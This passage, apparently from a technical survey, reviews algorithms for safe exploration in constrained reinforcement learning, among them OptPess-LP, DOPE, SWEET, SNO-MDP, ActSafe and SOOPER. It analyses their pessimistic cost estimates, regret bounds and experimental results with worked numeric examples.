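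How often the agent may take an untried action also depends on the maximum cost assumed for it. If the known action has zero cost and the limit is 0.2, the agent may take an untried action that might cost 100 only once in 500 episodes. If the designer cannot put an upper bound on the harm, then under this calculation the agent can never try the action.

Mixing works because the limit applies to an average. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a limit that applies to every step. An action is then safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to is safe. The agent checks this by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action that exceeds the limit is unsafe even if the agent rarely takes it.

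The robot may also be unsure how much its known action costs. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, analyse this case for one-step problems. They show that the agent can mix in the best safe policy with probability at least

$$\frac{\xi - w_0}{\xi - w_0 + w},$$

where $\xi$ is the slack, and $w_0$ and $w$ are allowances for uncertainty about the known policy and the best one. With a slack of 0.2 and allowances of 0.1 and 0.4, the probability is again 0.2. If $w_0$ is larger than the slack, the formula guarantees no mixture at all. The algorithm then runs the known policy to learn more about it, and the number of times it has to do so grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

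### OptPess-LP

The slack example has one decision per episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the principle to episodes with many steps, where the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a safe prior policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the budget $d$.

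At the start of each episode, OptPess-LP estimates the average reward and cost of each action and the probability of each next state. It counts separately for each step of the episode, and all the estimates get the same margin of error,

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(16 S^2 A T n/\delta)}{\max(N,1)}}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps per episode and $n$ is the number of episodes. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.

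The algorithm then adds a penalty of $(1+TS)\beta$ to the cost of each action. The first $\beta$ covers error in the cost estimate, and $TS\beta$ covers error in predicting where the action leads. Each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may be off by $\beta$, and arriving in a worse state can add up to $T$ to the later cost, because a single step costs at most 1. The reward bonus is $1 + 4T/(d-c_0)$ times the penalty. With ten steps and a slack $d-c_0$ of 2, that factor is 21.

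Next, the algorithm calculates the prior policy's pessimistic cost using the inflated costs. If it is at or above $(d+c_0)/2$, halfway between the policy's true cost and the budget, the agent runs the prior policy for that episode, which gathers data and narrows the intervals. Once the pessimistic cost is below the halfway point, the safe set expands to all policies with a pessimistic cost of at most $d$. The agent can then choose other policies that are close enough to the prior policy to qualify.

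OptPess-LP makes this choice by solving a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the probabilities $x_t(s,a)$ that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities. Further constraints make the probability of reaching each state match the estimated transitions. The solution is the policy with the highest optimistic reward in the safe set, and in state $s$ it takes action $a$ with probability

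$$\pi_t(a|s) = \frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_t(s,a')}.$$

The agent follows this policy for one episode, updates its counts and repeats the process.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within the budget in all $n$ episodes, including those at the start of training, when the bonus is largest. Like Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee, theirs covers the expected cost, not the actual cost of each episode.

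### What the guarantee costs in reward

Theorists measure lost reward by regret, the difference between the expected reward of the best policy within the budget and that of the agent's policy, added up over all episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of OptPess-LP is at most

$$\frac{T^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3 A n} \;+\; \frac{T^5S^3A}{\min\big((d-c_0)^2,\; d-c_0\big)}.$$

The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Halving the slack doubles this term.

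The one-step example shows where the slack comes in. Suppose the new action has a reward of 1 and the known action has none. Since the new action's true cost is 0.1, the best policy always takes it and earns 1. After 25 tries, pessimism permits it only two-thirds of the time. For this mixture to look as good as the best policy, the bonus must make up the difference:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(1 + 0.2\,\alpha) \ge 1,$$

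which requires a weight $\alpha$ of at least 2.5. A weight of 5, or one divided by the slack, is enough after any number of tries. A larger bonus makes the agent overestimate rewards by more, which raises the bound on regret. Liu and colleagues' proof uses the same kind of mixture between the prior policy and the best one.

The second term of the bound covers the episodes spent on the prior policy. For a world with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, the bound on their number is 20 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the slack raises it to 80 million. Both figures are worst cases, but they are large for such a tiny world.

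Some dependence on the slack $\xi$ is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $1/\xi^2$ on the regret in one-step problems. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $1/\xi$ on the term that grows with $\sqrt n$.

### Optimism about cost

Efroni and colleagues' algorithms plan with the lowest plausible cost, which removes the need for a safe prior policy. They can't avoid exceeding the cost limit altogether, because an agent that wrongly assumes an action's cost is low has to exceed the limit to discover the error.

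Suppose the new action in the slack example has a true cost of 0.5 and the estimate is accurate. The optimistic cost is 0.5 minus $1/\sqrt N$, which stays below the limit of 0.2 until the robot has taken the action 12 times. If the action's reward is high enough, the robot takes it in each of the first 12 episodes and exceeds the limit by a total of 3.6. It then starts mixing in the zero-cost action, but still too rarely. After 100 tries, the optimistic cost is 0.4, so the robot takes the new action half the time and incurs an expected cost of 0.25. After 10,000 tries, the expected cost is about 0.204.

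The excess per episode shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the total excess keeps growing in proportion to $\sqrt n$. With pessimism, the robot's expected cost approaches the limit from below, rising from 0.1 before the first try to about 0.167 after 100 tries.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for designers who know that a strictly safe policy exists and know its cost, but don't have the policy itself. It plans with optimistic cost estimates but lowers the budget from $d$ to $d - \varepsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. It replaces the linear program with a Lagrange multiplier and ordinary planning, which takes less computation.

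The total violation then has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. In this measure, later costs below the original budget offset early costs above it, and the reduced budget produces those lower costs. The early episodes still violate the constraint, and the bound is large enough to allow the greatest possible violation in every episode until $\varepsilon_k$ has fallen to half the slack. In the ten-state world above, that takes about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is useful for a long-run limit on something like energy use, but it does little to stop a robot from breaking vases in its first week.

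### DOPE and optimism about transitions

Heavy pessimism can keep an agent on its prior policy for a very long time. *DOPE* (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration; Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a second kind of optimism. Along with the policy, it chooses transition probabilities from all those consistent with the data, whereas OptPess-LP plans only with the estimated probabilities.

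On its own, this choice could be dangerous. The planner might use probabilities under which the robot's wheels never slip towards the vases, and find a policy that is within the budget only if they never do. DOPE prevents this by adding $T$ times the total margin of error in the next-state probabilities to the cost of each action. The added amount is large enough to cover the difference between the chosen probabilities and the true ones.

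DOPE also uses narrower intervals for nearly certain transitions. The main term in its margin is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the estimated probability, so for the same $N$ this term is about a fifth as large at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$.

The agent follows the prior policy for a fixed number of episodes before it starts to plan. That number is on the order of $T^4S^2A/(d-c_0)^2$, which is 2 million in the ten-state world, compared with 20 million for OptPess-LP. After that, every policy the agent chooses is within the budget with high probability, and the main term of the regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

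Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on small simulated problems with 20 runs each. In one, a wireless station sent video to a device whose buffer held up to 20 packets, and the task was to keep the buffer from emptying. Each use of the fast service incurred a cost of 1, and the budget was 5 over ten steps. The prior policy was the best one for a fifth of that budget. OptPess-LP and DOPE never exceeded the budget, while Efroni and colleagues' optimistic algorithm exceeded it significantly. DOPE's regret began to level off during the experiment, but OptPess-LP's was still rising linearly.

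OptPess-LP also stayed on its prior policy for a long time in a second, smaller problem because of the large surcharge it adds to its cost estimates. The problem had only three states, two actions and six steps, with a budget of 3 and a prior cost of 0.6. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, with a 1% failure probability over a million episodes, the prior policy's pessimistic cost takes more than 230,000 episodes to fall below 1.8, halfway between the prior cost and the budget.

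A less cautious prior policy gave DOPE slightly lower regret in these tests, even though it left less slack and the regret bound increases as slack decreases. This is probably because a less cautious policy also earns more reward while the agent is waiting, which the bound doesn't take into account.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) finds and fixes a small gap in DOPE's proof. The proof relies on the margin DOPE adds to its cost estimates never rising as data arrive, so that the prior policy stays feasible once it has passed the check. DOPE's margin can rise, so the paper replaces it with a slightly larger one that only falls.

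DOPE+ lowers the regret bound by a further factor of $\sqrt T$. DOPE multiplies errors about transitions by $T$, the largest possible future cost, whereas DOPE+ uses the fact that the variances of future costs cannot all be large at once. The coefficient of the main error term changes from $2T$ to $8\sqrt T$, which is smaller only if episodes are longer than 16 steps. The surcharge in DOPE+ also has additional terms.

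### Safe exploration without a task reward

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) applies pessimism to an agent that explores before it has a task. The agent learns how its environment works, then receives a reward function and possibly a new safety constraint, and must find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further.

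Their framework, SWEET, computes an uncertainty $U(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$, an upper bound on how wrong its estimated total reward or cost could be. In each episode the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; U(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_c(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the estimated cost. The same quantity is both the agent's only reward and the surcharge on its cost. As in OptPess-LP, the agent runs a safe prior policy until its estimates are accurate enough. In the version for finite problems, $U$ comes from an intrinsic reward proportional to $1/N$ for each action, and exploration stops once no policy in the safe set has an uncertainty above a threshold.

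An agent confined to a safe set can still learn about a policy outside it by mixing that policy with its prior one. Taking a route one time in five provides the same kind of information as always taking it, only more slowly. If the agent is certain about every permitted mixture of its prior policy and an unfamiliar one, it can't be very uncertain about the unfamiliar policy either. Huang, Yang and Liang prove that the uncertainty of any policy is at most $2/\tilde\kappa$ times the stopping threshold, where $\tilde\kappa$ is a part of the slack that the algorithm sets aside. If $\tilde\kappa$ is 0.1, the factor is 20, so the threshold has to be low.

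The title's claim depends on treating these margins as constants. Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted loss of reward, $\kappa$ the slack of the prior policy, and $\Delta$ the distance from the budget to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. All costs are on a scale where an episode costs at most 1. If the later task has no safety constraint, the number of episodes is of the order of

$$\frac{TS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

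compared with $TS^2A/\epsilon^2$ for the best unconstrained method. Safety therefore doesn't change how the number of episodes grows as the designer asks for more accuracy. With $\Delta = 0.1$, however, the bound is at least 100 times as large. If the later task has its own constraint, which can also leave a margin as small as 0.1, the $\epsilon$ term grows by another factor of 100.

The agent must also know the cost function before it explores. It starts out knowing that breaking the vases is bad, but it still has to learn which actions lead to them.

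A second version of SWEET handles large state spaces in which a few hidden features determine the transitions. It explores partly by taking random actions with probability $\kappa/6$ at two steps of an episode, and lowers the budget by $\kappa/3$ to allow for the cost these actions may add. It must be given a class of models that contains the true one, and a procedure that always finds the best-fitting model in that class.

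### Unknown and random limits

All of these algorithms are given the budget $d$. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider agents that must also learn this limit. Their examples are a car on unfamiliar roads, where visibility affects the safe distance, and a trial of a new drug whose safe dose nobody knows yet.

The SPOT algorithm is designed for a setting where the agent sees a noisy reading of the limit for each action it takes. SPOT averages the readings from a fixed share of the most recent episodes, such as the latest half, so the window grows as training goes on. It then adds or subtracts a margin of error. The pessimistic mode plans with the strictest limit the data allow, and the optimistic mode plans with the loosest. A designer can also blend the two.

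In both modes, the bounds on regret and total violation grow with $\sqrt n$. Even the pessimistic mode doesn't guarantee zero violation, because it applies a strict limit but still estimates each policy's safety optimistically. SPOT also starts without a safe policy, using random actions and a multiplier of zero. In its violation measure, as in the one for OptPess-PrimalDual, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

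Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic limits reduce violations but also lower reward. Their theorems support this only weakly, because the theorems compare upper bounds, and the bounds on violation are of the same order in both modes. Zuo and He also justify the moving window by saying that conditions change over time, but their convergence theorem compares the estimate with a single fixed expected limit, so it doesn't cover a limit that keeps drifting.

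### What large problems lack

These guarantees depend on visit counts, which would stay near zero for a robot that learns from camera images, so nearly every surcharge would stay at its maximum. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-counts can still provide a useful bonus, because a bonus only has to point the agent in a promising direction. But a cost surcharge has to be at least as large as the true error, and a neural network doesn't normally have a proven error bound.

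Computation is another obstacle. OptPess-LP solves a linear program with about $SAT$ unknowns before every episode. With a million states, ten actions and 1,000 steps, that is ten billion unknowns.

Kitamura and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of states by assuming that the agent is given a list of $m$ numbers describing each state and action, and that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear functions of that list. The agent can then use what it learns in one state to estimate the effects of actions in similar states.

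Their algorithm replaces the linear program with a search, before each episode, for the smallest weight on safety that satisfies the pessimistic constraint. The search halves the range of candidate weights at each step. If even the largest weight fails, the agent runs its safe prior policy. This avoids the delay of a multiplier that rises only after the agent has violated the constraint. The regret bound still contains a factor of $1/\xi$ and now grows with $\sqrt{m^5T^8n}$. The guarantee holds only if the linear description is correct, which a designer can rarely verify for a robot that learns from images.

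## Enlarging the set of behaviours known to be safe

Algorithms for robots that work with continuous positions or camera images cannot rely on visit counts, so they usually assume that similar states behave similarly. A measurement in one place then reduces uncertainty about nearby places, including some the robot has never visited. The robot can therefore start with a small safe set and enlarge it using measurements taken inside it.

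### Why reward alone does not enlarge the safe set

Suppose a robot moves along a strip of floor, and each spot has a safety value that must not fall below zero. The value changes by at most 1 per metre. The robot starts at 0 metres, where it has measured a value of at least 1. Every spot within 1 metre must then be safe, so the safe set runs from −1 to +1 metres.

The best reward in this set is 1, at the −1 end. The reward is 0 at +1, but 10 at 3 metres. An agent that maximises reward within its safe set goes to −1 and stays there. Optimism about reward doesn't help, even if the agent knows about the 10, because it is not allowed to visit a spot it cannot certify as safe. To reach 3 metres, it first has to visit +1, for no reward, and measure the safety value there. If that value is also at least 1, the safe set extends to 2 metres, and a similar measurement at 2 metres extends it to 3.

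A bonus for uncertainty gives the agent a reason to make these trips. Without a safety limit, the bonus can draw a robot into a group of vases. Here the agent chooses only among behaviours it has already certified as safe, and the bonus leads it to collect the data that certify more. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods designed to maximise reward do not meet this need. Its examples are optimism and Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on one randomly drawn model that fits its data.

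### Exploring only where return is possible

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) presents an early method that combines exploration bonuses with a limit on the risk of getting stuck. Guarantees for exploration bonuses usually assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which a crashed helicopter cannot do. The method drops this assumption and allows an exploration policy only if an agent recalled at a random time could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. Among these policies, the agent picks the one with the highest reward plus bonus.

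The agent is uncertain how the world works, so this probability has to take account of every model it considers possible. Planning with the average model would be unsafe. Suppose a robot's only way home is through a door that has an 80% chance of being permanently open and a 20% chance of being permanently locked. In the average model, each attempt to open the door has an 80% chance of working, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. In fact, the robot has a 20% chance of being stuck, because trying again doesn't help if the door is permanently locked.

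Moldovan and Abbeel correct the average model with a penalty for uncertain moves. For a move that either always works or never works, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it works. For the door this is 0.32, and the estimated chance $v$ of getting home satisfies

$$v = 0.8 - 0.32 + 0.2\,v,$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. The correction also makes the problem manageable. Deciding whether any policy meets the exact condition is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. With the correction, the agent only has to solve an ordinary planning problem for the way home and a constrained one for exploration.

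Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on terrain data from an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain heights, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
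| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The rover did just as badly with a requirement of 0.98 calculated from the average model without the correction. Safety and exploration therefore supported each other here, although the loosest of the three limits allowed much more learning than the strictest.

In small grid worlds, the explorer at first rejected some moves but allowed them once it had seen more of the map, so its set of permitted behaviours grew as a by-product of exploration. The main constraint concerns only getting stuck, so a rover that damages an instrument but can still drive home satisfies it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method also accepts other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe area.

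### SNO-MDP

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses a separate first stage to expand the known safe set. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, works on a grid map. The agent knows where each move leads, but it has to learn the reward and safety value of each cell. The safety value $g(s)$ must be at least $h$ at every step.

SNO-MDP models both quantities with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses measurements to predict a value for every cell, along with a margin of error that is smaller near the measured cells. This gives each cell a lower limit $l(s)$ and an upper limit $u(s)$ on its safety value. A new cell $s$ can join the safe set if the set already contains a cell $s'$ with

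$$l(s') - L\cdot\text{dist}(s,s') \ge h,$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the safety value can change with distance. This is the rule from the strip of floor, where $L$ was 1 and $h$ was 0. The agent must also be able to reach the new cell and get back through certified cells, so that it doesn't drive into a safe spot with no safe way out.

The agent considers safe cells whose upper limit is high enough that a good result there could certify new cells. It next measures the one with the widest gap between $u$ and $l$. Once all these gaps are narrow enough, expansion ends and the agent pursues reward within the safe set, using the highest plausible reward for each cell. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe cell in either stage. They also prove that it ends up with a nearly optimal policy for the area it can safely learn about.

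Fully expanding the safe set can waste many steps on cells that don't matter for the task. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test for stopping early. The agent plans using the lowest plausible reward for cells inside the safe set and the highest plausible reward for cells outside it that might still be safe. If the best plan stays inside the safe set, the agent stops expanding it. For example, a robot that can earn at least 5 per step inside the set has no reason to certify cells where it can earn at most 4.

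### A faster estimator for grid maps

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so an update with twice as many measurements takes about eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the two stages of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running sums for each cell. A new measurement changes only the sums for cells within a fixed radius $w$, so the update time does not grow with the number of measurements.

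The simplest version gives equal weight to all $N$ measurements within the radius. The margin of error is then

$$Lw + \frac{\nu\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2S\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}},$$

where $\nu$ is the size of the measurement noise, $S$ is the number of cells and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 cells, the margin is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below $Lw$, here 0.08, because the average includes neighbours whose safety values may differ. A cell close to the safety limit may therefore never qualify on the strength of its own measurements.

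Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe cell. The proof requires a safe starting area, known moves and a known value of $L$. On randomly generated grids, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP reached similar rewards without violations, but only SNO-MDP's computing time rose steeply with the number of iterations. The two algorithms differed more on a map of Martian terrain, where cells with a slope above 29 degrees counted as unsafe:

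| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe cells | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for expansion | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time for the reward stage | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The first row should be read with caution. The count of 1,979 safe cells doesn't fit Murali and colleagues' description of the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. SNO-MDP also ran with its early stopping rule, which leaves some cells uncertified by design, although its low reward suggests it stopped too soon here.

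The estimator's design saves computing time regardless of that count. But CoLSafe-MDP expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. This trade-off is worthwhile when the onboard computer is the bottleneck. For a rover that takes minutes to drive to each measurement, the extra driving could easily outweigh ten seconds of computing.

### ActSafe

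Most robots don't move between the cells of a grid, and engineers rarely know exactly what each action will do. ActSafe, the algorithm that As and colleagues developed, handles continuous states and actions with unknown dynamics. The agent knows the reward and cost functions, but it has to learn the function $f$ in

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + \text{noise}.$$

ActSafe's safe set contains policies instead of places, and the limit is an expected total cost of $d$ per episode. After $n$ episodes, a statistical model provides a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. ActSafe treats a function as plausible if it stays within a multiple $\beta_n$ of this uncertainty for all states and actions, and has done so after every earlier episode too. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst plausible function:

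$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f\ \text{plausible}} J_c(\pi,f).$$

A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if the set already contains a policy $\pi'$ with

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

The distance $D$ is an upper bound on how much more $\pi$ could cost than $\pi'$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the actions the two policies choose at step $t$, $C$ the highest cost of a single step, and $\nu$ the standard deviation of the noise. Then

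$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C\} + TC\,\min\left\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\nu},\,1\right\}\right)\right].$$

The first term accounts for the effect of a different action on the immediate cost, which can change with the action at a rate of at most $L_c$. The second accounts for the action leading to a different state, from which each later step could incur a cost of up to $C$. The next state can change with the action at a rate of at most $L_f$. More noise makes the second term smaller, because the distributions of next states under the two actions overlap more.

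Suppose an episode has ten steps, $C$, $L_c$ and $L_f$ are all 1, and $\nu$ is 0.1. If two policies differ by only 0.001 at every step, $D$ is already 1.01. With a budget of 2, the known policy must have a pessimistic cost of at most 0.99 for the new one to count as safe. If its pessimistic cost is 1.5, the new policy is left out of the safe set. Further episodes may rule out the worst models and lower this cost to 0.9, and the new policy then enters the safe set even though the agent has never tried it.

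ActSafe's intrinsic reward is chosen to shrink this pessimism. During expansion, the agent ignores the task and follows the policy

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\;\max_{f\ \text{plausible}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\right],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the current safe set. The planner uses whichever plausible dynamics promise the most uncertainty along the way, much as DOPE plans with optimistic transition probabilities. After a fixed number of episodes $n^*$, ActSafe drops the intrinsic reward and pursues the task within the safe set.

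### What the ActSafe theorem requires

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that, after enough episodes, the agent can find a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best in a certain reachable set. The required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length, so doubling $T$ multiplies that number by at least 64.

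The reachable set contains the policies that the agent could certify as safe in $H$ rounds of expansion if it knew every policy's cost to within $\epsilon$. This set may not include the best safe policy. Suppose a robot can safely pass a vase on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits it. If the robot starts with a policy that passes on the left, it may never reach one that passes on the right by taking small steps through safe policies.

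The proof requires at least one starting policy known to be safe. It also assumes Gaussian noise, continuous policies, and limits on how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. Most importantly, the model must be calibrated, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics are among the plausible functions after every episode. As and colleagues show that a Gaussian process meets this condition if the dynamics are smooth in a way that matches the process and their complexity is below a given bound.

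### Ten episodes with a Gaussian process

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The agent explored for ten episodes, then used its model to plan for the task. In the pendulum task, any angular speed above 6 incurred a cost, and the budget was zero.

ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring the pendulum task. A version that planned with only the average prediction $\mu_n$ did incur costs, and so did OPAX, which explores where uncertainty is high and has no safety limit. ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well. Because ActSafe was more cautious, it earned a lower reward on the final task than the other two.

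Even this test departs from the algorithm in the theorem. As and colleagues replaced the hard constraint with a large penalty and approximated the worst case by taking the highest cost among randomly sampled trajectories. The result supports planning with pessimistic costs, but the proof doesn't cover the safety observed in the experiment.

### Learning from images

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that predict what happens next. The disagreement between the networks serves as $\sigma_n$ in both the intrinsic reward and a cost penalty. Searching for the worst plausible dynamics would be too slow, so the planner adds a multiple of $\sigma_n$ to the cost of each step. The theory gives a value for this multiple, but As and colleagues tuned it by hand. A log barrier keeps the planned policy within the pessimistic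 budget.

Because untrained networks cannot predict danger, As and colleagues let every algorithm behave unsafely without penalty during a warm-up of 200,000 steps, 4% of the 5 million total. They compare this to collecting data under supervision. The claim that ActSafe is safe during learning applies only after the warm-up.

In the Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe then violated the cost limit far less than CPO and two algorithms designed for learning from images, though one of those two, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. The log barrier helped reduce ActSafe's violations. When As and colleagues replaced it with an augmented Lagrangian, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit during training despite the same warm-up.

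They also tested the effect of the intrinsic reward on three Safety Gym tasks that gave little or no reward until the agent was close to success. ActSafe did much better on all three than a baseline that explored only for the task reward, and it exceeded the cost limit only once. An exploration bonus can thus greatly improve learning without many violations, as long as the agent has had a warm-up and seeks uncertainty only within a pessimistic limit.

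On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million exploration steps, whereas OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that the safety limit left ActSafe with a smaller space to explore, so it found the rewarding states sooner. A similar effect is likely only where the useful states are inside the safe area.

### SOOPER

An agent that only explores during its first episodes may do nothing useful in them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, an algorithm that learns the task while expanding its range of safe behaviour. It starts with a safe prior policy, which may come from a simulator or existing data, and switches to that policy whenever the policy being learned is about to take too much risk.

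ActSafe certifies a whole policy before an episode begins, whereas SOOPER checks each action as the episode unfolds. The learning policy may take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only if

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d.$$

The sum is the cost the agent has already incurred. $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent follows the prior policy instead.

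Suppose the budget is two broken vases, the robot has already broken one, and the discount is negligible. The next action has a pessimistic future cost of 0.6, which brings the total to 1.6. This is within the budget, so the robot takes the action, and no vase breaks. The action after that would bring the robot closer to the vases and has a pessimistic future cost of 1.1. The total would be 2.1, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. If the robot had not broken a vase earlier, it could have taken this action too. Tracking the actual cost lets the agent use whatever budget remains to visit states that the prior policy would avoid.

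The estimate $Q_n$ adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$ at every step. The proof requires a large weight on this penalty. The weight is about 5,900 for a discount factor of 0.99, four state dimensions, noise of 0.1, $\beta = 2$, a maximum cost of 1 and a model smoothness constant of at most 1. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the estimated cost of a step, so the prior policy stays in control until the model is very accurate.

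If the model is calibrated and the other assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise, and a prior policy that is safe under all the dynamics considered plausible at the start. This policy must also keep its costs low from any state, because the agent may hand control to it in a state it would never have reached by itself.

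### One objective for the task, exploration and expansion

SOOPER trains its learning policy in a simulation based on the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the agent would have to hand over control to the prior policy in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that state.

This gives the agent a reason to avoid the handover if it can safely earn more on its own. Suppose driving close to the vases triggers the prior policy, which then earns at least 4 by taking a slow route. If the agent can keep control on a slightly wider path and earn 7, it learns to take that path. If the best it can do alone is 3, it learns to let the prior policy take over. The simulated problem has no separate cost constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

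The full objective adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (w_{\text{explore}}+w_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)\right],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the task reward, including the final reward at a handover. One weight is for discovering better rewards and the other for reducing the pessimism that triggers handovers. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so in practice they form a single exploration bonus. As the model improves, $Q_n$ falls, the prior policy takes over less often, and the agent can follow more of its own policy.

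*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that the total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N.$$

Here $\Gamma$ measures how much information about the dynamics a given amount of data can provide. If it grows slowly, the average loss of reward per episode goes to zero. Because of the exponent, the bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. Very smooth dynamics can satisfy this strong condition, but rougher ones may not.

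ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy it can find after expansion, so its reward may be arbitrarily low until then. SOOPER's bound counts the reward lost in every episode, which matters for a machine that has to work while it learns. However, ActSafe's separate expansion phase doesn't depend on the task, so an engineer can use the same model for several tasks, whereas SOOPER concentrates on states that matter for its current task and may learn little about the rest. Wachi and Sui's early stopping rule is a compromise that keeps the separate phases but uses the reward to decide when to end expansion.

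### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tests SOOPER on five simulated tasks. In each task, the prior policy came from a simulation with somewhat different dynamics, and all the algorithms compared started from that policy. The paper reports the highest cost during training, with each cost averaged over a batch of 128 episodes.

SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks. Its final reward was at least as high as that of every other algorithm that met the limit on the same task. The comparison included SAILR, which also falls back on a safe policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it learned from small greyscale images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. The main experiments do not include ActSafe, so they don't show whether combining the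 phases works better in practice.

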